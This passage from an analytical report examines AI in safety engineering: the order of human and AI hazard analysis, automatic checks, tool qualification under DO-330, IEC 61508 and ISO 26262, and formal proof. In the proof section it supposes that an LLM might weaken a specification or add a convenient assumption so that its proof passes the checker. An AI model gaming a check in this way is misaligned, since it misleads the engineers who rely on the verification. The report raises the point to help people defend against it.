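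In the second arrangement, k engineers and the AI analyse the system separately, and a lead engineer merges the results. Siddique allows for blind spots that they all share. In effect, 30 per cent of issues are of a kind that can catch everyone out (ρ = 0.3), and everyone misses 40 per cent of those (q_shared = 0.4):

share found = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

With three engineers, this gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35, or 88 per cent.

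In the third, the AI does only clerical work, such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards. The danger is that a task that looks clerical turns out to need judgement. An AI tidying the fuel tank's HAZOP might merge two similar rows, for example, and lose one of the causes. Siddique gives such a mistake a probability of 3 per cent (ε = 0.03) and assumes that it would affect half of the issues (δ = 0.5):

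share found = q_h × (1 − ε × δ) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 84 per cent

In the fourth, the engineer completes her own analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps. She accepts 70 per cent of its valid suggestions (η_accept = 0.7), and seeing her list narrows the AI's own search by 30 per cent (ρ_rev = 0.3):

share found = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

This comes to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 90 per cent, the best of the four.

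### How far to trust the model

Siddique acknowledges that his values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. But his warning about weak drafts doesn't depend on the exact values. If the AI finds 65 per cent of issues, the reviewer has to keep at least 67 per cent of her normal ability to find the rest, or the result will be worse than if she had worked alone.

In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers found one in seven of the faults that GPT-4 missed, compared with half of all faults when they reviewed from scratch. This suggests that reviewers keep about 28 per cent of their ability when the AI goes first, which is better than Siddique's 10 per cent but far below 67 per cent. Using 28 per cent, Siddique's formula gives 73 per cent for AI-first review.

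His other results are less secure. He calculates how good the AI must be before AI-first review does no harm, and prints the answer as 0.74. If a stands for the product of the four effects, his formula is:

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × q_h)

With his own values, this gives 0.84. An AI that found 74 per cent of issues would bring the total to 76 per cent, nine points below what the engineer would find alone. A company that relied on the printed threshold could therefore adopt a tool that made its analyses worse.

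The 88 per cent figure for independent work is almost no evidence about AI, because it comes from comparing three engineers with one. If the AI contributes nothing, the formula still gives 87.8 per cent. The formula also contradicts the model's starting point, since it gives 77.5 per cent for one engineer without AI, whom Siddique defines as finding 85 per cent. For one engineer with the AI it gives 84.3 per cent, which would mean that adding the AI's list to hers removed some of her own findings. If the two missed issues independently, they would together find 94.8 per cent. The true figure depends on how often they miss the same issues, which nobody has measured for hazard analysis.

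Siddique says time pressure also applies to the engineer's first pass in the fourth arrangement, but he leaves it out of the formula. If managers cut her time there by 40 per cent, as he assumes for AI-first review, her own share falls to 51 per cent and the total to 67 per cent. Going first would then be slightly worse than reviewing a draft. In this model, having the engineer go first helps only if she has enough time to do the analysis.

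Finally, the AI's ability matters more in the model than Siddique claims. He writes that a tool improves or degrades the analysis "depending entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". If the AI finds 90 per cent of issues, AI-first review finds 91 per cent, which is more than the engineer finds alone. Engineer-first work finds 92 per cent, so the order makes a difference of less than one point before rounding, compared with 22 points for the weaker AI. A field experiment that Siddique cites is also evidence that capability on the task matters a great deal. Among 758 consultants, AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities.

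All four formulas count only missed issues, and they assume that a reviewer keeps every real issue in the AI's draft. They leave out false entries, which were the majority in the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues. A worksheet could therefore score well in this model even if many of the causes it listed were not real.

### What happens when people commit first

Most experiments on the order of work have asked people to diagnose, rate or classify something. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 members of the public looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Psychologists call these requirements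 cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements and push people to think.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. Designs that forced participants to pause raised this to 27 per cent, but people without AI were right 49 per cent of the time. Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no difference, with 57 per cent right compared with 56 per cent for participants who saw the suggestion at once. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use. The three designs did about equally well, so the study is evidence for making people pause in general, rather than for making them commit to an answer first.

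A person who commits to a right answer may still abandon it later. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements how likely it was that defendants were guilty. In one case, the supposed AI contradicted the evidence. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group then saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43 per cent were right, compared with 34 per cent of the second group at the same step. That difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases again found almost no difference once both groups had seen the AI's errors.

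These participants were not experts, and specialists may defend their first answer more firmly. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent.

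The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with it. This protected them somewhat from its errors, but they also missed some of its correct advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw the AI first. When the AI was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent. Their overall accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the AI-first group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, seeing the AI first made little difference to how often radiologists followed its flags, perhaps because they took more care with those findings.

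The most relevant trial of a language model favours AI-first work, if anything. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after. The three-point difference in final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect anything much below ten points. However, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

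| Study and measure | Saw the AI's answer first | Committed or paused first |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment: right with the AI's wrong verdict on screen | 34% | 43% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: right overall | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues: overall score | 85% | 82% |

The AI's accuracy helps explain this pattern. In the last two studies, the AI alone did better than the specialists, with or without its help, scoring 94 per cent for accuracy on the X-rays and an average of 87 per cent on the written cases. People who relied on it therefore gained more than they lost. Committing to an answer first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. The right order for hazard analysis therefore depends partly on how well the tool does the task compared with the company's own engineers.

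None of these tasks closely resembles a HAZOP, however. A physician listing three diagnoses for one patient answers a short, defined question, whereas an engineer looking for every way a tank could overflow has to decide what to look at. An AI draft can influence that choice even if every statement in it is true.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

The order also affects the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared the physicians' and the AI's lists of diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI had not seen the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases. When it had seen them, its list did so in 48 per cent, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. An engineer who pastes her HAZOP into a chatbot and asks what is missing may therefore get back her own list with little added.

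This weakens Siddique's fourth arrangement but is easy to avoid. The company can give the AI only the drawings and the description, and have it write its analysis without seeing the engineer's. The engineer finishes her own list and then examines the items that appear only on the AI's. Once the AI's independent list is saved, she can still show the AI her list and ask for more items.

Someone then has to decide which items to keep. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule for this in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also has not seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and faked videos. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who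 received AI advice.

The rule did better because people are reluctant to change their minds. Those who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person independently agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. The rule did 10.4 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. On those figures, the rule does better on average if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. Even then, it may do serious harm if the AI's errors concern the worst hazards.

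Engineers could use the rule for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether an overflow belongs in the highest severity class. If a question has two possible answers, an engineer is right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and their errors are independent, they would disagree in about 40 per cent of cases. If a second engineer of equal skill decided those cases, the final answers would be right 89 per cent of the time. The errors may well not be independent, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on the same rule, stresses that the rule's success depends on how closely human and AI errors correlate. In a hazard list, a cause that both the engineer and the AI missed produces no disagreement, so the rule cannot reveal it.

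### What engineers have built so far

Engineering tools exist for both orders. LASAR, described in Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)*, puts the AI first. It classifies driving situations as relevant or irrelevant and proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and examples. Engineers then approve or change them. The institute reports that this made engineers more confident in the quality of the analysis, but it gives no figures for errors or time. Greater confidence is weak evidence of quality, since a persuasive reason for a wrong rating would also make engineers more confident.

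*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Shentu and Trapp think the analyst must lead the work, so their assistant only suggests further causes for an existing fault tree. For the tank, the analyst might draw a branch for "trip fails to stop the pump", and the assistant might suggest that maintenance staff had left the trip disconnected. They demonstrate the assistant on a lane-keeping system for cars. A demonstration can show that the suggestions are useful, but not whether the analyst would have found more causes by spending the same time with a colleague.

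Engineers may not like working before the AI does. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They mostly preferred to see the AI review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference is weak evidence of which order finds more faults, but a company that requires engineers to work first should expect some to skip that step.

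### What each order costs

Siddique gives only two figures for the time AI might save. He describes managers cutting a 40-hour analysis to 24 hours because the AI writes the draft, and he assumes that help with clerical work cuts the time it takes by 30 per cent. The table below also uses three invented figures: a quarter of the 40 hours is clerical, merging several analyses takes eight hours, and considering the AI's extra suggestions takes four. His formulas give the shares of issues found, assuming every first pass gets its full time.

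| Arrangement | Engineers' hours | Issues found if the AI finds 65% | Issues found if the AI finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 40 | 85% | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 24 | 68% | 91% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately | 128 | 88% | 88% |
| AI does clerical work only | 37 | 84% | 84% |
| One engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 44 | 90% | 92% |

If the weaker AI goes first, the company saves 16 hours but misses 17 more issues in every 100, which would be a very bad trade-off for a fuel depot. With the stronger AI, putting the engineer first takes 20 more hours and finds less than one more issue in 100. That could still be worthwhile if the extra issue might cause an explosion, but the company might find more issues by spending those hours on a second reviewer or a site visit.

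The 24-hour figure may be too optimistic. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers saved no time even when they started with a review that listed every planted fault, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. If an AI draft saves no time either, the main reason for letting the AI go first disappears.

For short decisions, committing first adds very little time. The radiologists in both of Fogliato and colleagues' groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Everett and colleagues' physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Berger and colleagues' rule takes more work, because a second person has to decide 22 to 49 per cent of cases. They suggest saving the most experienced people for this role, which would also suit a company with few senior safety engineers.

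### Which tasks justify a first pass

The engineer should go first when the main danger is an omission, the consequences are severe and nobody can check the result for completeness. Identifying the hazards of a new plant meets all three conditions, as does drawing the top levels of a fault tree or deciding which people and organisations belong in an STPA. Doing this work also teaches the engineer how the plant can fail, which is the benefit Alexander describes. She should have the normal amount of time, and the AI should produce its own list without seeing hers.

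For ratings, it's enough for the engineer to write down a severity or a response time before she opens the AI's answer. This takes a minute or two and gives the company a record of how often the AI changed her mind. Given Agudo and colleagues' results, she shouldn't settle a serious disagreement with the AI on her own.

The AI can reasonably go first when the task is to convert, format or extract, because the engineer can check the output against a source. It can also go first in a routine update of an existing analysis if the company has measured the tool's miss rate on similar work and found it lower than its engineers'. A compromise is for the engineer to spend an hour or two listing the main hazards before she reads the AI's draft. This would take much less time than a full analysis and might keep the draft from severely narrowing her search, but nobody seems to have tested it on a hazard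 analysis.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis under each arrangement. To settle the question, researchers would need to give every arrangement the same number of engineers and the same hours, which his own comparison does not do. They could plant known hazards in unpublished designs and randomly assign engineers to work alone, review an AI draft, or write a draft before seeing an AI list. In the last group, half of the engineers would use an AI that had seen their draft, and the other half would use an AI that had not. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model would show how much the answer depends on the model's capability. The researchers should also count the false entries that engineers accept.

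Such a study is feasible, at least for large differences. Each arrangement would need about 94 planted hazards, or five analyses with 20 hazards each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 68 and 85 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the gap between 85 and 90 per cent would take about 680 hazards per arrangement, or 34 analyses and some 1,400 hours of engineers' time. Both hazard counts are minimums, because an engineer who misses one hazard is likely to miss related ones. A single company could afford the smaller study, which would show whether reviewing AI drafts is doing serious harm. Several companies or a regulator would probably need to share the cost of the larger one.

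## Which AI outputs can be checked without relying on a reader?

A program can check an AI output if engineers can state exactly which requirements the output has to meet. They can do this for the dimensions of a part, the behaviour of a short piece of code or the arithmetic in a fault tree, but not for the completeness of a hazard list. Somebody still has to decide what the program checks, and it will miss any fault those checks don't cover.

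### A different check for each task

Tan proposes dividing a project into units of work and deciding for each one whether AI takes part and how the company accepts the result. There are six possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | What decides whether the company uses the result | Example for the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A program tests the AI's output against an approved specification | AI writes the trip's code, and a program tests it |
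| Statistical acceptance | A score whose error rate the company has measured on similar cases | AI classifies components on thousands of similar drawings |
| Human judgement over an AI draft | An authorised person accepts, changes or rejects the draft | AI drafts the HAZOP |
| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person produces the result | An engineer writes the HAZOP and considers the AI's suggestions |
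| Established tool | A conventional program does the work, as before | Fault tree software calculates the overflow frequency |
| No AI | People do the work | A technician inspects the trip's wiring |

The company considers its options in a fixed order. If an established program does the job and AI would add nothing useful, the company keeps the program. If AI can't help or isn't allowed to, people do the work. If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to become the final product, the company uses it only for advice. For everything else, the company uses a deterministic check if it already has one, not merely if someone could write one. Without such a check, it uses statistical acceptance if it has calibrated a score. Otherwise, a person judges the AI's draft.

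Tan doesn't rank the arrangements, because they guarantee different things. A sound deterministic check guarantees that the output it checks meets the specification. Statistical acceptance limits the average error rate. Human acceptance guarantees only that a named, authorised person made the decision, which may be wrong.

Each unit also needs a record of its requirement, its evidence and, where AI produces the result, what happens if the output fails its check. Without a fallback, a company whose draft fails on the day of a deadline will be tempted to loosen the check.

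### The wing spar

Tan tried the scheme on the structural analysis of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Of the 17 units of work, one used a deterministic check, six kept established tools, four relied on human judgement of AI drafts, and six relied on human judgement with AI advice.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry. A checking program then measured the holes, stiffeners, outlines and overall size against an approved specification. Tan had first tested the checker on 32 cases, some with deliberate faults, and it gave the right result for every one. The AI had three attempts before an engineer would take over, but its first attempt passed all 23 checks.

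Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The software divides the part into a mesh of small elements, and its result is trustworthy only if it barely changes when the elements are made smaller. Tan's criteria, fixed in advance, required the stress to stay below a limit and to differ by no more than 5 per cent between the medium and fine meshes.

The rule excluded the clamped end of the spar, where Tan expected an unreliable stress peak. Elsewhere in the flange, the strip along the spar's edge, the highest stress was 246.5 megapascals. The medium mesh had given 182.6, which is 25.9 per cent lower, and a still finer mesh might have given a higher figure. The evaluation program therefore reported that the stress had not converged, and the decision went to an engineer. Without the mesh comparison, an engineer would probably have approved the result, because the aluminium starts to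 deform permanently only at 469 megapascals. The same program passed the spar on buckling, where the safety factor was 4.8 against a required 1.5 and hardly changed between meshes.

The unexpected peak was at the corner where the load was applied, which the rule did not exclude. The AI-written program passed its automatic checks. The gap was in the criteria, which AI had helped to draft and Tan had read and approved. A later calculation showed that the flange stress changed by only 0.2 per cent away from the ends. Tan could easily have rewritten the rule and reported a pass, but left it unchanged and recorded the gap as a limitation.

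The study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence of its benefits. Tan designed the scheme, ran the analysis once and made all the human judgements. Tan did not compare the scheme with engineers' usual way of working, so nobody knows whether it saved time or caught more errors. One accepted program is also almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed. The statistical arrangement remains untested because it needs many similar cases and the study covered only one spar.

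### A sound checker with an incomplete specification

The corner of the spar illustrates the main weakness of automatic checking. Tan distinguishes the gap between the specification and the checker, which may have a bug, from the gap between the real requirement and the specification, which may leave something out. A mathematical proof can sometimes close the first gap but usually not the second, because most safety requirements start as ordinary language.

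The fuel tank's trip must prevent an overflow when the controller fails. An engineer might specify this as "when the trip's sensor reads 95 per cent or more, the stop signal shall be on within five seconds". A checker could establish that the code does this for every possible reading. But if the trip shares a sensor with the gauge and that sensor sticks below 95 per cent, the trip never sends the stop signal and the tank overflows. The code still meets the specification, because the specification did not require a separate sensor.

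*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024) has a similar example from cars. Given a formal specification for a module that detects the steering fluid level, GPT-4-turbo wrote code that met all 33 proof goals, but a separate check marked the code as not equivalent. The proof can't show whether the difference was harmless or concerned behaviour that the specification left open.

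The same experiment also shows that weaker automatic checks can miss failures. When GPT-4-turbo worked from a high-level description in ordinary language, its code compiled without warnings and followed a well-known set of rules for safety-critical programming, but it met only 5 of 23 proof goals.

Tan derives a formula for when an automatic check improves on the old process. If the checker is sound, and the fallback for rejected outputs works as well as the old process would have, then:

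change in share of correct results = share accepted × (old error rate on those cases − share of accepted outputs that meet the specification but not the real requirement)

Suppose the checker accepts 80 per cent of the AI's outputs, and engineers would have got 3 per cent of those cases wrong. The company's overall error rate falls by 1.6 percentage points if 1 per cent of the accepted outputs miss the real requirement, but rises by 1.6 points if 5 per cent do, even though the checker has made no mistakes. The engineers' error rate has to be measured on the accepted cases only, because these may be easier than the rest. The calculation also relies on a large number of similar cases, so it doesn't apply to a one-off design.

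### How engineers qualify a tool

Safety engineers relied on fallible software tools long before LLMs. Tool qualification formally demonstrates that such a tool can be relied on for a stated task. How rigorous this must be depends mainly on how much harm the tool's errors could do and whether something else would catch them.

In aviation, engineers follow DO-330, a companion to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, to qualify software tools. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts this approach but does not require it, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Engineers first ask whether the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity without anyone verifying its output. A tool whose output is independently verified needs no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification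 Impacts* (2020). Most projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they test the program it produces.

If the tool does need qualification, the next step is to decide what it could do wrong. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* sets out three criteria, which engineers combine with the level of the aircraft software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D for software whose failure would have minor effects. The result is a tool qualification level (TQL):

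| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers use its result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the user needs no evidence of how the supplier built the tool. An LLM that only looks for faults in code might therefore be easier to qualify than one that writes the code, as long as it isn't used to justify dropping another check. The company would still have to show that the LLM does its stated job.

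IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, explains that a T1 tool produces nothing that can contribute to the safety system's executable code, a T2 tool can miss errors in that code but not introduce them, and a T3 tool can introduce them. A company using a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification and has to qualify each new version.

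These classes fit LLMs badly. The standard's examples of T1 tools include a text editor and a requirements tool that doesn't generate code. An LLM that drafts the trip's requirements resembles these tools, but if it writes 105 per cent instead of 95, the error will reach the code. A company that puts this LLM in T1 may therefore be following the standard's examples while ignoring its definition of the class. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for requiring no risk analysis for a T1 tool, even when the tool's errors could affect safety.

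For cars, ISO 26262 uses two ratings to assign a tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, for high confidence that the error would be prevented or caught, to TD3, for low confidence. Every TI1 tool gets TCL1, while a TI2 tool gets the TCL with the same number as its TD rating. TCL1 requires no qualification. The name "tool confidence level" is confusing because a higher level means that the company needs more evidence, not that it has more confidence in the tool.

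*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) notes that the user of a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification applies to one specific application. A supplier can help with test reports and documentation, but an AI product that another company has qualified for brake software would still have to be qualified for the tank.

### An LLM that writes the trip's code

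Suppose an LLM writes the code for the tank's trip, which needs SIL 2. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, as EL-Sayed presented it in November 2024, has a detailed method for this. The LLM falls in the highest of three impact classes, because it generates code and can introduce errors into a safety function. The required level of qualification, called TUS, then depends on how the company detects those errors and on a safety impact grade from 1 to 4, which appears to follow the SIL:

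| Safety function | Errors detected in the generated code itself | Errors detected in something derived from it, such as the compiled program | No such detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | No minimum | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| SIL 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| SIL 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

At SIL 2, the LLM needs no minimum level if the code itself is checked, but it needs TUS-2 if there is no check at all. In that case, the draft highly recommends assessing the tool in its setting, controlling its configuration, managing known problems and collecting a history of its use. A useful history is hard to collect if the supplier replaces the model every few months.

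When a tool is used at SIL 4 without a check on its output, the draft also highly recommends evidence of the tool's architecture, module design, and module testing with coverage. It is hard to see how any supplier could provide this evidence for an LLM, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can trace it through modules to written requirements, as they can for a conventional program.

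The requirement therefore depends mostly on the independent check, and the company has to be honest about what that check detects. The lightest requirement applies if the check finds the errors that the tool can introduce. A conventional code generator may have a limited range of typical faults, but an LLM can make almost any mistake a programmer can. A developer reading the code should be treated as a weak check, since developers working from scratch in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found only half of the planted faults. Testing every input range or proving the code against a specification gives a much better reason to choose the first column.

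If the company uses another program as the check, it may have to qualify that program, but this is usually easier than qualifying the AI. In a study for NASA, Wagner and Cofer considered this approach for model checkers, which are complex programs that search for violations of a specification. The model checker would write out a proof of its result, and only the simpler program that checks the proof would need to be qualified. A company can treat an LLM the same way, leaving it unqualified and testing its work with a simpler, qualified program.

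### New standards for AI tools

ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification for AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. They plan for the requirements to cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, which includes the LLM that writes the trip's code. The existing technical report contains only information and advice, as the testing company Nemko points out.

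BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts that is developing the new series. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. For now, companies have to work mainly with the older tool rules.

Railways may get specific guidance sooner. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, reproduced in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, states that AI can be part of a tool in class T1, T2 or T3. It advises companies to record the versions of models, data and external services, and to consider keeping local copies in case a supplier withdraws a tool. The amendment adds no technical requirements.

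Version records help when investigating an error, but they don't guarantee that the same prompt will produce the same code again. This matters less when the AI is only a drafting tool, because the trip runs the code that engineers checked. A company should therefore store that exact code with its test results, and repeat the checks if it generates the code again.

### Should companies qualify the workflow instead?

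Some engineers think regulators should judge the whole workflow rather than focus on qualifying the tool. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. The paper also suggests that AI could improve the evidence by helping a company record the reasons for a decision as it makes it, instead of reconstructing them later for the certifier.

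Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, also focuses on process but is much more sceptical. He says code "developed" by an LLM can't satisfy IEC 61508, because the standard has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. An LLM might generate a statement that it had met them all, but no person would take that statement seriously. Analog Devices' *desirable properties of software* gives a reason for such requirements. Under the standard, the desired properties of software come from applying suitable techniques rigorously throughout development, and a single test at the end would not replace that work.

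Ladkin's argument is strong against a company that asks an LLM for finished code and a declaration of compliance, but weaker against engineers who use an LLM only for part of the programming and write the requirements, plan the tests and keep the records themselves. An assessor can check whether these engineers met the 50 requirements by examining what they did.

The case for judging the whole workflow is convincing because errors pass from one step to the next. A qualified code generator that is given the wrong trip setting will still implement it. Tan makes the same point about the wing spar, where a correct evaluation program that receives the wrong stresses will produce the wrong verdict. His records cover each unit separately, and even together they don't guarantee that the whole analysis is correct.

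Gaps can also occur between units. A company might tell its reviewer to examine only what the automatic checks don't cover. If a property of the trip is in neither the specification nor the reviewer's instructions, nobody will check it, so someone has to compare the complete list of checks with the original requirement.

Approving a workflow does not show that it finds errors. The argument in *AI as Consumer and Participant* relies on verification by qualified people, and experiments show that people often miss errors in AI output. A company qualifying a workflow should therefore measure how many errors get through it. To do this, the company still needs information about the tool, because a new model may make different mistakes that the workflow catches less well.

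### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI system is a useful additional check because it can read a long document cheaply and may notice things that people overlook. However, its agreement is weak evidence that the first system is right. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

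Suppose a company uses two models to look for hazards, and each misses 20 of 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss about four of the same hazards. But if the second model misses 12 of the 20 that the first one missed, 12 hazards remain, three times as many. The company would therefore have to measure how often its models miss the same hazards, even if the models came from different suppliers.

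A company can still use agreement between models as one input to a statistical acceptance score if it calibrates the score against trusted answers. Correlated errors don't invalidate the calibration, but they can make agreement worse at separating good outputs from bad ones, so the company may have to accept fewer outputs to keep the same error rate.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs as reviewers of safety cases and similar arguments. They turned established review criteria into precise rules, gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and judged how coherent, useful and informative the resulting reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, and most of the models reviewed relatively well. But some reviews contained hallucinations or were too generic to help, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine them.

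Those measures describe the quality of the comments but don't show how many of an argument's real faults a model finds, which is what an assessor needs to know. The models are also older, and newer ones probably write better reviews. Planting known faults in unpublished safety cases would be a more informative test.

Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument in such a case may focus on its presentation instead. An LLM that points out possible gaps could direct their attention to the substance.

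A more specialised program could examine the argument's structure. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* compares assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human ones and reports that the model captured their content better than the links between claims and evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the links scored 0.18 in one dataset and 0.50 in the other. The finding about content is less secure because the formula pairs each human claim with the most similar available AI claim without requiring a minimum similarity, and the average similarity was very low.

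The researchers also trained a program to predict which elements of an argument belong together. Given one real link and one false one, it would rank the real link higher about 76 per cent of the time. That may be accurate enough to suggest where a reviewer should look first, but not nearly accurate enough to approve a safety case. Even a correct link doesn't establish that the evidence is sufficient.

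### When AI writes the proof

Mathematical proof offers a much stronger check on an AI's work. In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies that every step follows from the stated assumptions, so the LLM that writes the proof doesn't need to be reliable. If it fails a hundred times before the checker accepts a proof, the company can still use that proof.

AI systems can now write such proofs at large scale. Companies that make safety software have tended to reserve formal proof for small, critical programs because it takes specialists a long time. If an LLM can write the proof, a company could move more code from human review to a deterministic check. Regulators already provide for formal proof, since the aviation guidance that the FAA recognises includes a supplement on formal methods.

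Engineers have begun to try similar checks on AI-written car software. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes tools that work the same way whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. In preliminary trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o sometimes produced code with the intended interface even without the contract, a formal description of that interface. The researchers still needed the contract to verify that the code behaved correctly at the interface.

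As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the limiting factor. If the same LLM writes the specification, the code and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three, and the checker will still accept them. An LLM might also make a proof easier by weakening the specification or adding a convenient assumption. For example, if it assumed that the level never exceeds 90 per cent, it could prove any statement about how the trip behaves at 95 per cent, because the assumption rules that level out. A company should therefore approve the specification and the permitted assumptions before the AI starts the proof, and have a program reject any change to them. An AI can help draft them, but Tan would still require an authorised person to accept them, because no computation can decide whether they express what the engineers meant.

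The proof also covers only the software. It can't show that the sensor works, that 95 per cent is a safe setting or that the hazard analysis is complete. But engineers must write down their assumptions to produce it. A proof that the trip prevents an overflow when the gauge sticks would need the assumption that the trip's own reading remains correct. An engineer who checks that assumption against the wiring diagram has a good chance of discovering that the trip and the gauge share a sensor.

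## What does rigorous oversight consist of in daily work?

Oversight is rigorous if a company decides in advance who will check which parts of an AI draft, against what and for how long, and then measures how many errors the checkers miss. Engineering bodies have recently published plenty of advice on who is responsible and what to check, but much less on how to measure whether the checking works.

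### One hazard analysis from request to signature

Suppose the fuel depot plans to fill its tank faster and needs a new HAZOP of 200 rows. An engineer working without AI would take 40 hours to write it, or 12 minutes a row. The table shows one way to do the work with an AI draft. The steps draw on recent professional guidance, but the hours are invented.

| Step | Who | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
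| Request | Lead engineer | Sets the limits of the study, selects the current drawings and confirms that the company has tested this version of the tool on HAZOPs | 1 |
| First pass | Lead engineer | Lists the main hazards before seeing any AI output | 4 |
| Draft | Tool | Writes 200 rows from the drawings, without seeing her list | – |
| Seeding | Quality engineer | Plants five errors in the review copy and restores the original rows after the check | 3 |
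| Row check | Lead engineer | Compares every row with the drawings, at five minutes a row | 17 |
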